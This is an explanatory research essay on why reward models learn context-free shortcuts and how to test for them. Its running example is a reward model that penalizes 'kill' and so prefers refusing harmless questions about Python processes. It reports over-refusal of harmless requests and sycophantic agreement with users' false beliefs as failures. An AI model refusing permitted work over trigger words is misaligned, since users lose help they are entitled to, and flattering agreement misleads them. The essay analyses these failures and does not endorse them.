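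The pairwise gaps may also be inconsistent, with the gaps from A to B and from B to C not summing to the gap from A to C. Suppose three prompts are equally likely. Response A beats B by 10 on the first prompt and ties on the others, and B beats C by 10 on the second prompt and ties on the others. The prompt-free gap is about 1.1 between A and B and between B and C, but 8.9 between A and C, so no single set of prompt-free scores fits all three. The mismatch is small when the gaps are small, and it cannot arise if each response appears in only one pair, as is common in preference data.

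### Penalizing a word and reacting to one

In the "kill" example, suppose the context-free shortcut subtracts 2 from the reward of any response containing the word, and the trigger-word shortcut adds 2 to the reward of a refusal whenever the prompt contains the word. The table compares their preferences when the refusal is "I can't help with that."

| Prompt | Helpful response | Context-free shortcut prefers | Trigger-word shortcut prefers |
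|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | Run the *kill* command | The refusal | The refusal |
| How do I stop a Python process? | Run the *kill* command | The refusal | Neither |
| How do I kill a Python process? | Press Ctrl+C | Neither | The refusal |
| How do I stop a Python process? | Press Ctrl+C | Neither | Neither |

The two shortcuts make the same error on the original question, but rewording either the question or the answer shows which one a model has learned. Fixing them also requires different data, namely correct answers that contain "kill" for the context-free shortcut and harmless questions that contain it for the trigger-word shortcut.

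The trigger-word shortcut depends on the prompt, so it belongs to the prompt-related reward even though it ignores most of the context.

Ordinary wording can also be a trigger. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* defines a refusal trigger as the wording left in a harmful training prompt without its explicitly harmful parts. For example, removing "a bomb" from "Give me step-by-step instructions for building a bomb" leaves a phrase that could just as well end in "a bookshelf". In the experiments, the harmless requests that language models refused were closer to such triggers in the models' internal representations than the harmless requests they accepted. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly individual words drive refusal. Both works study language models rather than reward models.

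Other shortcuts fit neither description. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) considers "overlap bias" among other biases, and measures it by the share of a response's words that also occur in the prompt. A rule that rewards overlap uses both the prompt and the response, and can reverse its ranking of two responses when the prompt changes, but it only counts shared words.

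### Hard cases

Some context-free preferences are correct. A fluent answer is better than a garbled one for almost any question, so a reward model can judge fluency well without the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, divide the causes of a preference into a contextual signal and a "context-free artifact", which depends only on the two responses. Their examples of artifacts are length, formatting and stock phrases such as "Sure, here is the response:", and they want the reward model to ignore all artifacts. Their definition, read literally, also covers fluency, which a reward model should not ignore. But even the preference for fluency is not basic in Sen's sense, because Pitis and colleagues wrote a context in which the user wants examples of bad responses and asks for them to be rated highly.

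The right length for a response depends on context, since a user may want one sentence or an essay. The rule "prefer the longer answer" is context-free because it ignores this difference. Mao and colleagues deliberately reversed length preferences by taking prompts for which the longer response had won and adding a request for the shortest possible response. A narrower context-free rule, such as a penalty for repeating the same paragraph, could be right almost everywhere.

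A context-free rule can draw fine distinctions within a response. Suppose a history teacher asks what a propaganda poster said, and the answer quotes a slur from the poster and explains its purpose. A rule that penalizes the word would score this answer like an insult. A better rule could use the rest of the response to distinguish quotation from abuse, while ignoring the prompt. It would still be context-free, because it would give the answer the same score even if the system prompt said that the readers were six years old.

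Agreement with the user is a shortcut that depends on context. Suppose one user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and another believes that it is Canberra. A reward model that scores the agreeing answer 2 points higher will prefer "Sydney" for the first user and "Canberra" for the second. If such users are equally common, the prompt-free gap is zero, and the decomposition classifies the whole preference as prompt-related. A large prompt-related reward therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless groups sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, with cues that do not depend on the prompt. This grouping fits a flattering tone, which is visible in the response alone, but not agreement with a belief, which depends on what the user has said.

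### When the response reveals its context

An answer often repeats its question. "To kill a frozen Python process, run this command" reveals most of the prompt, so a reward model could classify the request as harmless from the response alone. It could correctly rank this response above a refusal and, when the prompt asks how to commit murder, rank a refusal above instructions. The helpful responses to the two prompts differ, so a sufficiently detailed context-free rule can fit both labels, although a simple penalty on "kill" cannot.

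Lu and colleagues used this leakage to train a decoder that estimates a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. They trained it on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, and used its error to measure how far a response strays from its prompt. In a test on 300 preference pairs, the error was lower for the preferred response than for a stylistic rewrite of it in up to 87.7% of cases. The responses evidently carried information about what the user had asked, but the error was little better than chance at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones.

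Refusals reveal much less about the prompt, because "I can't help with that" could follow almost any request. Lu and colleagues found that a safe refusal can look off-topic beside a dangerous answer that addresses the question directly, so they switch off their correction when the preferred response looks much more off-topic than the rejected one.

Leakage cannot help when the response omits the deciding fact. The same explanation of a drug's maximum dose might suit a nurse and endanger a patient in crisis, and "Yes, go ahead" doesn't show what is being approved. In such cases the correct ranking of the same two responses can reverse from one prompt to another, so a context-free rule cannot be right for both prompts. Leakage also complicates the decomposition. If a response restates its question, few other prompts could plausibly have produced it, so the one-half condition may count a well-founded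 preference as prompt-free.

### Annotator bias and goal misgeneralization

Annotator bias means that the labels depart from the intended standard. If raters choose longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, a reward model that favours length has learned their behaviour correctly. Thin coverage can produce the same rule from correct labels if the longer answer happened to be better in the contexts the data covered. One way to distinguish them is to give the same raters a question for which the short answer is clearly better. If they still choose the long answer, the labels are biased. If they choose the short one and the reward model does not, the reward model has learned a shortcut. More labels from the same raters could correct the shortcut but would reinforce the bias.

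The two problems can occur together. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a slight preference for longer and more positively framed responses in both the dataset and the reward models trained on it. Each feature had only a weak effect on its own, but together they could amplify the bias.

With a context-free shortcut, the reward itself is wrong, whereas in goal misgeneralization the reward is correct but the system trained on it learns the wrong goal. Suppose a program learns to play a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, and it is rewarded only for collecting the coin. It may learn to run to the right, and keep doing so after someone moves the coin, because the training levels never distinguished running right from collecting the coin.

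In a chatbot, either failure could produce the same refusal. If "kill" appeared only in harmful requests during reinforcement learning, a language model might refuse the Python question even if its reward model was perfect. Developers can check by scoring the refusal and the correct command with the reward model. If the command scores higher, the reward model is correct on that question.

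## Why training settles on a rule that ignores context

The argument's third premise is that when a context-free rule and a contextual rule fit the preference data about equally well, training produces the context-free one. The Bradley-Terry loss does not explain this, because it depends only on the reward gaps for the training pairs. Two reward models with the same gaps on those pairs have the same loss, however differently they score responses to a new prompt. If training favors one of them, the cause must be how it searches for a solution. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn a simple function when several fit the data.

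### What "simple" means

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several non-equivalent notions of simplicity. For this argument, a rule can be simple because small weights can express it, because a network learns it early, or because it has a short description. "Penalize 'kill'" is simple in all three senses. It needs one weight, every pair containing the word helps teach it, and it takes two words to state. A rule that also checks whether the target is alive and whether the text is fiction needs more weights, more examples and more words.

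The feature with the simplest boundary can differ from the one with the widest margin. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which networks could use either of two features. A single threshold separated the classes on one feature, and the classes lay in alternating bands on the other. The networks relied on the single-threshold feature even when the banded one had a wider margin.

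### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A reward model applies a penalty of w0 + w_i to a response that contains "kill" in context *i*. The weight w0 applies in every context, and w_i applies only in context *i*. Training picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that match the target penalties exactly. Gradient descent on squared error reaches the same solution if all the weights start at zero.

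Suppose the data contain 99 harmful contexts, each with a target of −1. Setting every w_i to −1 and w0 to 0 fits the data, with a sum of squares of 99. Setting w0 to −1 and every w_i to 0 also fits, with a sum of 1. The best solution is close to the latter. Since w_i must equal −1 − w0, training minimizes

w0² + 99(1 + w0)²,

which gives w0 = −99/100 = −0.99 and w_i = −0.01. In a context that the data do not contain, w_i stays at zero, so the penalty is −0.99. The Python question receives almost the full penalty, although no training example had anything to do with software.

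Now add nine harmless contexts with a target of 0. Each needs a weight of its own that cancels w0, so training minimizes

w0² + 99(1 + w0)² + 9w0²,

and w0 = −99/109 = −0.91. The reward model now handles all nine harmless contexts correctly, but only because each has its own weight of +0.91. They are stored as exceptions, a pattern that a later section looks for in real reward models. A tenth harmless context would still receive −0.91. Even 99 harmless contexts would only bring w0 to about −0.50, and every new context, harmful or harmless, would get that average.

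Finally, suppose the reward model has one more weight, *h*, which applies whenever the purpose is harmless. The penalty in a harmless context becomes w0 + h + w_i, and training minimizes

w0² + h² + 99(1 + w0)² + 9(w0 + h)².

The solution is w0 = −99/100.9 = −0.98 and h = +0.88, so the penalty in a new harmless context is about −0.10.

| Training contexts | "Harmless purpose" weight | Sum of squared weights | Penalty, new harmful context | Penalty, new harmless context |
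|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 harmful | No | 0.99 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 99 harmful, 9 harmless | No | 9.08 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| 99 harmful, 9 harmless | Yes | 1.86 | −0.98 | −0.10 |

The last two rows use the same data. When the reward model has a feature that the harmless contexts share, the contextual rule needs much smaller weights than a list of exceptions, so the pressure towards small weights now favours the contextual rule. Simplicity bias therefore favours whatever features many examples share, including features of context. Training settles on a rule that ignores context when the reward model has no such feature for it or was trained on too few examples that need one.

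The same example connects small weights with early learning. All 99 harmful examples change w0 on the first step of gradient descent, but only one changes each w_i, so w0 moves 99 times as far. The harmless examples start with the correct penalty of zero, but their penalties become wrong as w0 falls. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model with a sufficiently strong shortcut, the loss similarly falls early in training on examples that agree with the shortcut and rises on those that contradict it.

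### From squared error to logistic loss

The Bradley-Terry loss is a logistic loss with no exact targets. It keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses widens. If a reward model can rank every training pair correctly, further training makes its weights grow without limit, so there is no final set of weights with a sum of squares to compute.

The weights do settle on a direction, however. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, apply a theorem by Soudry and colleagues to a reward model that learns only its final linear layer. The rest of the network turns each prompt and response together into a fixed list of numbers, h(x, y), called a hidden representation. As training continues, the direction of the final layer's weights *u* approaches the solution of this problem:

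minimize ‖u‖² subject to u · (h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)) ≥ 1 for every training pair.

Logistic loss thus also leads to the smallest weights that fit, with "at least 1" in place of an exact target. In the worked example, the harmful contexts now require −1 or lower. Suppose labellers prefer the answer containing "kill" in the nine harmless contexts, rather than being evenly split as a target of 0 would imply. Those contexts then require +1 or higher. Without the harmless-purpose weight, a new harmless context gets −90/109 = −0.83, so the reward model ranks the responses wrongly. With the weight, it gets +0.80, and the ranking is correct.

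Developers stop training long before this limit, but logistic loss also affects what the reward model learns before then. Each pair influences the weights in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of its label. Once a shortcut ranks most pairs correctly by a wide margin, the model learns very little more from them, even about context. Most of the remaining influence comes from the pairs that the shortcut ranks wrongly, so the number of these pairs matters a great deal.

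### Main effects before interactions

In statistics, a main effect is the effect of one feature averaged over the others, and an interaction is a change in that effect when another feature changes. The rule "responses with 'kill' are worse" describes only a main effect, so it can't capture a preference that reverses between contexts, which requires an interaction.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small network that could learn either a context-dependent rule or a shortcut. The correct label depends on whether two inputs match (the XOR, or exclusive-or, function), so neither input predicts anything alone. A third input agrees with the label except in a share λ of the examples. They prove that a two-layer network trained with logistic loss learns the third input first and exponentially fast. The large margins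 this shortcut produces then suppress learning of the XOR rule. If λ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The effect is weaker when exceptions are common, but the shortcut still dominated in a simulation with 100 inputs and 10% exceptions. With a large enough share of exceptions, the network learned XOR in some neurons and kept the shortcut in others. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give formulas for an idealized single neuron, where λ is the share of exceptions. The shortcut alone settles at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ), and the XOR feature then grows at 2λ(1 − λ) times that margin. By these formulas, cutting the exceptions from 10% to 1% makes the XOR feature grow about four times more slowly.

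Language models also learn simple patterns before complex ones. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) used synthetic copies of text datasets that preserve interactions among words only up to a chosen order. A GPT-style model stopped improving on the low-order copies within 500 training steps but kept improving on the higher-order ones throughout training. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that language models first learn how common each word is and which words follow which.

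This evidence has two limits. As *Position* also points out, networks may learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are frequent. That would make little difference to the argument, because the shared weight in the worked example prevails by being useful in so many contexts. More seriously, the reversal in the "kill" example may be quite easy to learn. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks strongly encode interactions among a small share of the inputs or nearly all of them, but weakly encode those in between. The "kill" example involves only two words, "kill" and "process", so a network should be able to encode their interaction. A reversal that depends on clues spread through half a conversation would be harder to learn.

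The training procedure also affects which rule a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that in simple linear networks, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, while an idealized version of Muon, a newer method for updating weights, learns common and rare patterns more evenly. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that updates computed from the whole dataset favour shortcuts, while updates from small random batches, the usual practice, favour the correct features. But LaBonte and Muthukumar's network adopted the shortcut even though it learned from random batches, so which rule the updates favour depends on the assumptions of each analysis. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved only for certain settings that networks learn in steps of increasing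 complexity, and the question remains open for deep networks over a full training run.

### How much data a contextual rule needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the description-length sense of simplicity to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. Suppose someone wants to record all the labels in a dataset as compactly as possible. They can write down a rule and then record whatever the rule fails to predict. For *N* examples, the total cost is

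bits to describe the rule + N × (average bits per label, given the rule).

Describing a rule takes a fixed number of bits, while encoding its errors takes more bits as the data grows. A shortcut therefore gives a shorter total description until *N* passes some threshold, after which a more accurate rule does. Suppose a contextual rule for "kill" predicts every label but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong for one pair in 12, as in the worked example, it needs an extra 0.41 bits per label, and the contextual rule gives the shorter total after about 2,400 pairs containing the word. If the shortcut is wrong for one pair in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 88,000 pairs.

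Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. Networks had to decide whether a digit was above or below 5, and the digit's colour provided an easier but unreliable clue. The researchers estimated the description length of each feature from how quickly a network learned to use it. They varied the reliability and complexity of the features and compared the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another. The correlation was 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

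More data did not always help. Some images also carried watermarks that predicted the label very well, but using them required the network to memorize many patterns. With enough data, networks stopped using the digit's shape and relied on the watermarks, which would fail on images from elsewhere. Training on a larger dataset favours whichever rule best predicts the labels, and in preference data that rule may rely partly on the labellers' own habits.

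### Answers without the premise or the image

Researchers had documented rules of this kind in language and vision datasets before reward models became common. In natural language inference, a system decides whether a hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given a premise, so the hypothesis alone should rarely determine the answer.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses, without the premises. On SNLI, a large dataset built from image captions, the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the more varied MultiNLI, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35%.

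The classifier succeeded because many crowd workers took the same shortcuts when writing the hypotheses. Each worker read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Workers often made a sentence false by adding a negation, or merely possible by adding a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". True hypotheses tended to be short and to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors".

Models given the premise seem to have used these clues too. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that the premise-free classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, even though it had the premise for both. Some of the gap may instead come from examples that are hard for any system.

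The clues also appear in datasets other than SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports a finding by Poliak and colleagues that models without access to the premise did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the clues in data written by language models as well as by crowd workers. Classifiers trained without premises on one model's data worked much better on other models' data than on SNLI, so different language models may leave similar clues. This matters for preference datasets in which language models write the responses.

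In visual question answering, the missing context is an image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy, because the people who wrote the questions could see the images and mostly asked about things in them.

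To repair the dataset, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original. The workers picked an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They could not find one for 22% of the questions. For the rest, the same question appeared with two images and two different answers, so no rule based on the question alone could get both right.

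| Training data | Test data | Question only | Best model with image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% | 12.2 points |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 54.2% | 12.8 points |
| Balanced, same size as original | Balanced | 41.5% | 56.1% | 14.6 points |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0% | 59.1% | 16.1 points |

The second and third rows isolate the effect of balancing the training data. Balancing raised the image model's accuracy by 1.9 points and left the question-only model's almost unchanged, so the gain came from better use of the image. The gain was small for so much work. Pairs of prompts that reverse a preference would serve the same purpose for a reward model, and a later section discusses them as a remedy.

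### When every single-word clue is misleading

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, turned these findings into a general argument about language data. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries any information about the label:

P(label = 1 | feature i is present) = 1/2 for every feature i.

In reviews, "amazing" usually appears in praise, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. A competent reader works out the opinion from the whole sentence. On this view, any correlation between "amazing" and the label reflects how the data came about rather than what a reader needs to know.

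Gardner and colleagues model a biased collector who draws balanced examples but discards some of those that contradict an expected association. If the collector discards a share *r* of them, then

P(label = 1 | feature is present) = 1/(2 − r).

If a collector of safety data discarded 90% of the harmless uses of "kill", 91% of the remaining uses would be harmful. Collecting more data in the same way would not change that percentage. It would only make the correlation between "kill" and harm easier to detect and easier for a reward model to learn.

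Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI for correlations with its labels and found many more than earlier methods had, including weak ones for common words such as "for" and "to". They then gave trained models single words as input. For each label, the 50 words most strongly associated with it raised the models' probability of that label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points compared with the 50 least associated. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model might treat the same words differently in a sentence.

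They also link thin coverage to simplicity bias. A rule's sensitivity is the number of single-feature changes that would change the label. When examples are scattered over an enormous number of possible texts, almost no two differ in just one feature, so the data give little evidence of how sensitive the true rule is. A rule with low sensitivity can then fit the data perfectly, and a learner that favours simple rules will tend to choose it even if the true rule is highly sensitive.

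The definition is too strict for reward modelling in general, because a reward model should learn some preferences, such as a preference for fluent text, as main effects. The argument applies to features like "kill".

### Rewards implicit in a language model

The form of the reward model also affects which cues it uses. The reward models described so far are explicit: a separate linear layer, or scoring head, computes the score from the hidden representation. A language model can also provide an implicit reward, based on how much more probable it makes a response than a reference model does:

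r(x, y) = β · log [ P_model(y | x) / P_reference(y | x) ].

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, uses this formula to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues asked why implicit rewards often rank new responses less accurately than explicit rewards do, even when both are trained from the same starting model with the same data and loss.

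They worked out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other response *y′* to a prompt *x′*. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the explicit reward changes in proportion to

h(x′, y′) · (h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)).

Training raises a new response's reward if its representation is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The exact words matter only through the representation, so the reward for a paraphrase with the same meaning should rise too. The change in the implicit reward, however, also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Similar representations raise the new response's reward when the tokens match but can lower it when the tokens differ, so training on "I agree" may reduce the reward for "Certainly".

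Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as chosen, and four that disagreed. After training, both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

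The difference was smaller on realistic data. The researchers used UltraFeedback to train reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary test pairs, explicit rewards averaged 75.2% accuracy and implicit rewards 64.6%. On paraphrased or translated responses, explicit rewards averaged 66.5% and implicit rewards 60.2%. But on math and code, which differed in subject from the training data, implicit rewards did better, averaging 72.0% against 62.1% for explicit rewards. So reliance on tokens is not all that determines how well a reward generalizes.

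These tests changed the wording of responses but not the context, so they do not measure how often either kind of reward misses a preference reversal. A separate head can reverse a preference when the context changes only if the hidden representation already combines prompt and response, for example in a feature for "a command that does what this user asked".

### Whether pretraining makes context cheap

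The main objection to the premise is that the language model behind a reward model probably already has features that distinguish the two senses of "kill". In the worked example, pretraining would supply the harmless-purpose weight, and with that weight, nine examples nearly removed the penalty. Marty and colleagues similarly argue, in terms of description length, that pretraining already supplies much of the information needed to describe the contextual rule, so a network can adopt it with less data.

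The size of this benefit depends on how strong the feature is. Suppose the harmless-purpose feature has strength *s*, so that it contributes *s* times its weight to the penalty. With *s* = 1, the penalty in a new harmless context is −0.10, as before. With *s* = 3 it is −0.01, but with *s* = 0.1 it is −0.84, because a weak feature would need a large weight to have much effect. A language model may represent the relevant distinction too weakly for preference training to use it.

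Preference training also needs examples that show the feature matters. With no harmless contexts in the data, the harmless-purpose weight stays at zero and the penalty stays at −0.99, however prominent the feature is. One harmless context shrinks the penalty to −0.49, three shrink it to −0.25, and nine to −0.10.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani et al., 2020) found a similar dependence in real models. On inference and paraphrase tasks, pretrained models resisted shortcuts better than models trained from scratch because they generalized from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as the others. Pretraining reduces the number of counterexamples the data must contain, but some are still needed.

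Those models were small by current standards, and contextual features might be more prominent in larger ones. The evidence suggests that scale helps but doesn't solve the problem. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines reward models that should judge responses to images but can rely on the text alone. Overall accuracy improved as the models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, but models of every size did poorly on some datasets unlike their training data.

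In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained text reward models from Qwen3 language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where superficial cues are a poor guide to quality, standard training gave 41.3% accuracy for the smaller model and 49.8% for the larger, while guessing would give 50%. Both scored above 90% on the easy part. The larger model was also trained on longer texts, so its advantage may not be due to size alone.

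Studies of larger models concern language models rather than reward models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned accidental correlations from those examples, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. *Caliper* (2026) measures how far models rely on familiar wording in questions about cause and effect. The accuracy gap it attributes to wording averaged 6.7 percentage points for nine models of 70 to 671 billion parameters and 7.6 for a group of much smaller models. The objection depends on how many examples of a reversal a large model needs, which neither paper tests.

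## Tests that change the context and keep the responses

Researchers can test whether a trained reward model uses context by scoring two responses to one prompt, changing the prompt, and scoring the same two responses again. If the reward model has learned a context-free rule, the difference between the two rewards stays the same. The test works even when nobody knows which feature of the responses the rule depends on.

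Suppose the original prompt is the question about a Python process, and the responses are the *kill* command and a refusal. The table shows how the gap should change.

| New prompt | Correct change in the gap | Change under a context-free rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in other words | None | None |
| No prompt | Towards an average over the prompts that could have led to these responses | None |
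| A request for a birthday poem | Usually towards zero | None |
| The same question, after a system prompt that forbids advice on managing the server | The sign reverses | None |

A context-free rule gives a response the same score however the prompt is reworded, so stable scores on the rewording test are not evidence of good judgment. The clearest test is to add a system prompt that reverses which response is better. A context-free rule ranks the responses the same way with and without the system prompt, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

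### Unrelated prompts

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, with unrelated prompts. They took response pairs from two datasets in the model's training data, computed each pair's reward gap with its own prompt, and then recomputed it with prompts drawn at random from the dataset. The new gaps varied from prompt to prompt but centred on their original values, so a response that had won by a wide margin still won by about as much on average, even when neither response had anything to do with the prompt.

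The right gap here is debatable. Someone who asks for a birthday poem and gets either a Linux command or a refusal has little reason to prefer one to the other, so the gap should be close to zero. But if one off-topic response is garbled or insulting, most people would still choose the other. An ideal reward model would therefore keep some gaps and shrink many others, since it no longer matters which response answers the original question better. Gaps that stay centred on their original values seem too large, but this standard doesn't determine exactly how much they should shrink.

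The test is also far from normal use. In best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, a reward model scores responses that a language model generated for the given prompt. A reward model could misrank off-topic responses and still use context well when both responses are relevant. QRM-Llama3-8B may also have memorized some of the winners, because the pairs came from its training data.

The prompt can affect two responses' scores even when the gap between them is stable. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored responses under the wrong prompts, and the scores from two Skywork reward models fell by more than three standard deviations. This drop helps when choosing the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts, which is the task they study. But any part of the drop that two responses share cancels out of the gap, so a test of context use has to measure gaps or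 rankings.

Off-topic prompts also affect Mao and colleagues' estimates of prompt-free reward. For most public datasets, they cannot calculate how likely each prompt was to produce a given pair of responses, so they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the remaining weight equally among randomly drawn prompts. Much of the estimated prompt-free gap may therefore come from prompts that neither response answers.

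### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question. They tested four reward models for mathematics. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct and are not trained on preference pairs. A language model wrote several solutions to each question, and each reward model picked one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four benchmarks.

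| Reward model and number of solutions | No reward model | Question shown | Question removed | Wrong question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The outcome model was trained to judge whole solutions. The other three are process models, which score each step, and the researchers used the last step's score.

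Most of the improvement remained when the question was removed. The smaller Skywork model provided 1.7 of its 2.1 points, and the Llama outcome model provided 7.4 of its 10.4. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since on one benchmark the larger Skywork model did better without the question (41.9%) than with it (39.3%).

Showing the wrong question removed about half of the smaller Skywork model's benefit and nearly all of the larger one's, and it made both Llama models slightly worse than using no reward model. The reward models therefore do not ignore the question. If they did, showing the wrong one would have made no difference either. An ideal reward model would also lose its benefit in this test, because none of the solutions answers the question shown and it would have no basis for picking the one that answers the original question correctly.

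Xu and colleagues also measured how much individual scores changed. Removing the question changed them least, showing the wrong question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. This is reasonable, because a solution that starts with 12 apples does not answer a question about 17 apples.

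Together, the results suggest that these reward models check for consistency. A worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers and goal, so a reward model can check whether the steps follow from one another even without the question. When the question is included, the model can also check whether the solution matches it. A rule that ignored the question would explain why removing the question had little effect, but not why the wrong question or the wrong numbers hurt performance so much.

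Removing the question had only a small effect, and Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check consistency instead of understanding the problem. The effect may have been small only because few solutions misread the question. In these tests, a consistent solution was usually also correct. A consistent solution can still be wrong if it answers a misread question, for example by finding a rectangle's perimeter instead of its area. A reward model needs the question to detect that error, and the researchers did not report such errors separately from ordinary mistakes.

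Removing context does much more harm when the response does not repeat that context. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave AI judges the same outputs with and without the material that the outputs had to respect. In one case, the question was how much it typically costs to build another storey onto a home. The assistant replied that the passages it retrieved did not settle the matter, although one gave a range of prices per square foot. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it flagged the error when it also saw the passages.

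On one benchmark, Kumar and colleagues compared three judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone. Without the source, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, where guessing would give 0.5. With the source, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Seeing the source made more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In another experiment, showing the judge the user's question neither helped it find more errors nor reduced its false alarms, whereas the source helped because the answer had to agree with it.

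### Contexts that reverse a preference

A response-only baseline is the score a model can reach by looking at the responses and ignoring the context. If this baseline is high, a good test score is weak evidence that a model uses context. On Preference Bench, which supplies a criterion for each comparison, the reward model UltraRM scored 88.8% without the criterion and 91.0% with it. The benchmark barely tested whether UltraRM understood the criteria, because the better response was usually obvious without them.

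Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the response-only baseline is 50% by design. Each item has one prompt, two responses and two contexts, and the preferred response under one context is the worse one under the other. A model that ignores the context must choose the same response under both, so it is right exactly once per item. In one item, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and one response covers nutrition and history while the other covers economics.

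The context is either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion states in one sentence what matters, such as the economic impact of pineapple on the food industry. A scenario describes a situation from which the model must infer what matters. For the pizza prompt, one scenario describes a student writing for a nutrition class, and the other describes a student preparing for a business competition. The researchers generated the dataset with GPT-4 Turbo, then checked 100 samples of each form by having people choose between responses without seeing the labels.

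| Evaluator | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B, as a judge | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People | – | 97% | 95% |

These scores rule out the strongest version of the argument, in which reward models learn only context-free rules. UltraRM could not have reached 87.6% without using the criterion. But the models did much worse with scenarios, while the people did almost as well as with criteria. To put a rough number on this, imagine a model that follows the context in a share *q* of cases and uses a fixed ranking in the rest. Its expected accuracy would be

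q + (1 − q)/2.

By this measure, UltraRM followed the criterion in about 75% of cases and the scenario in about 55%. The items were fairly easy once the context was known, because the researchers designed the dataset to avoid ambiguous labels.

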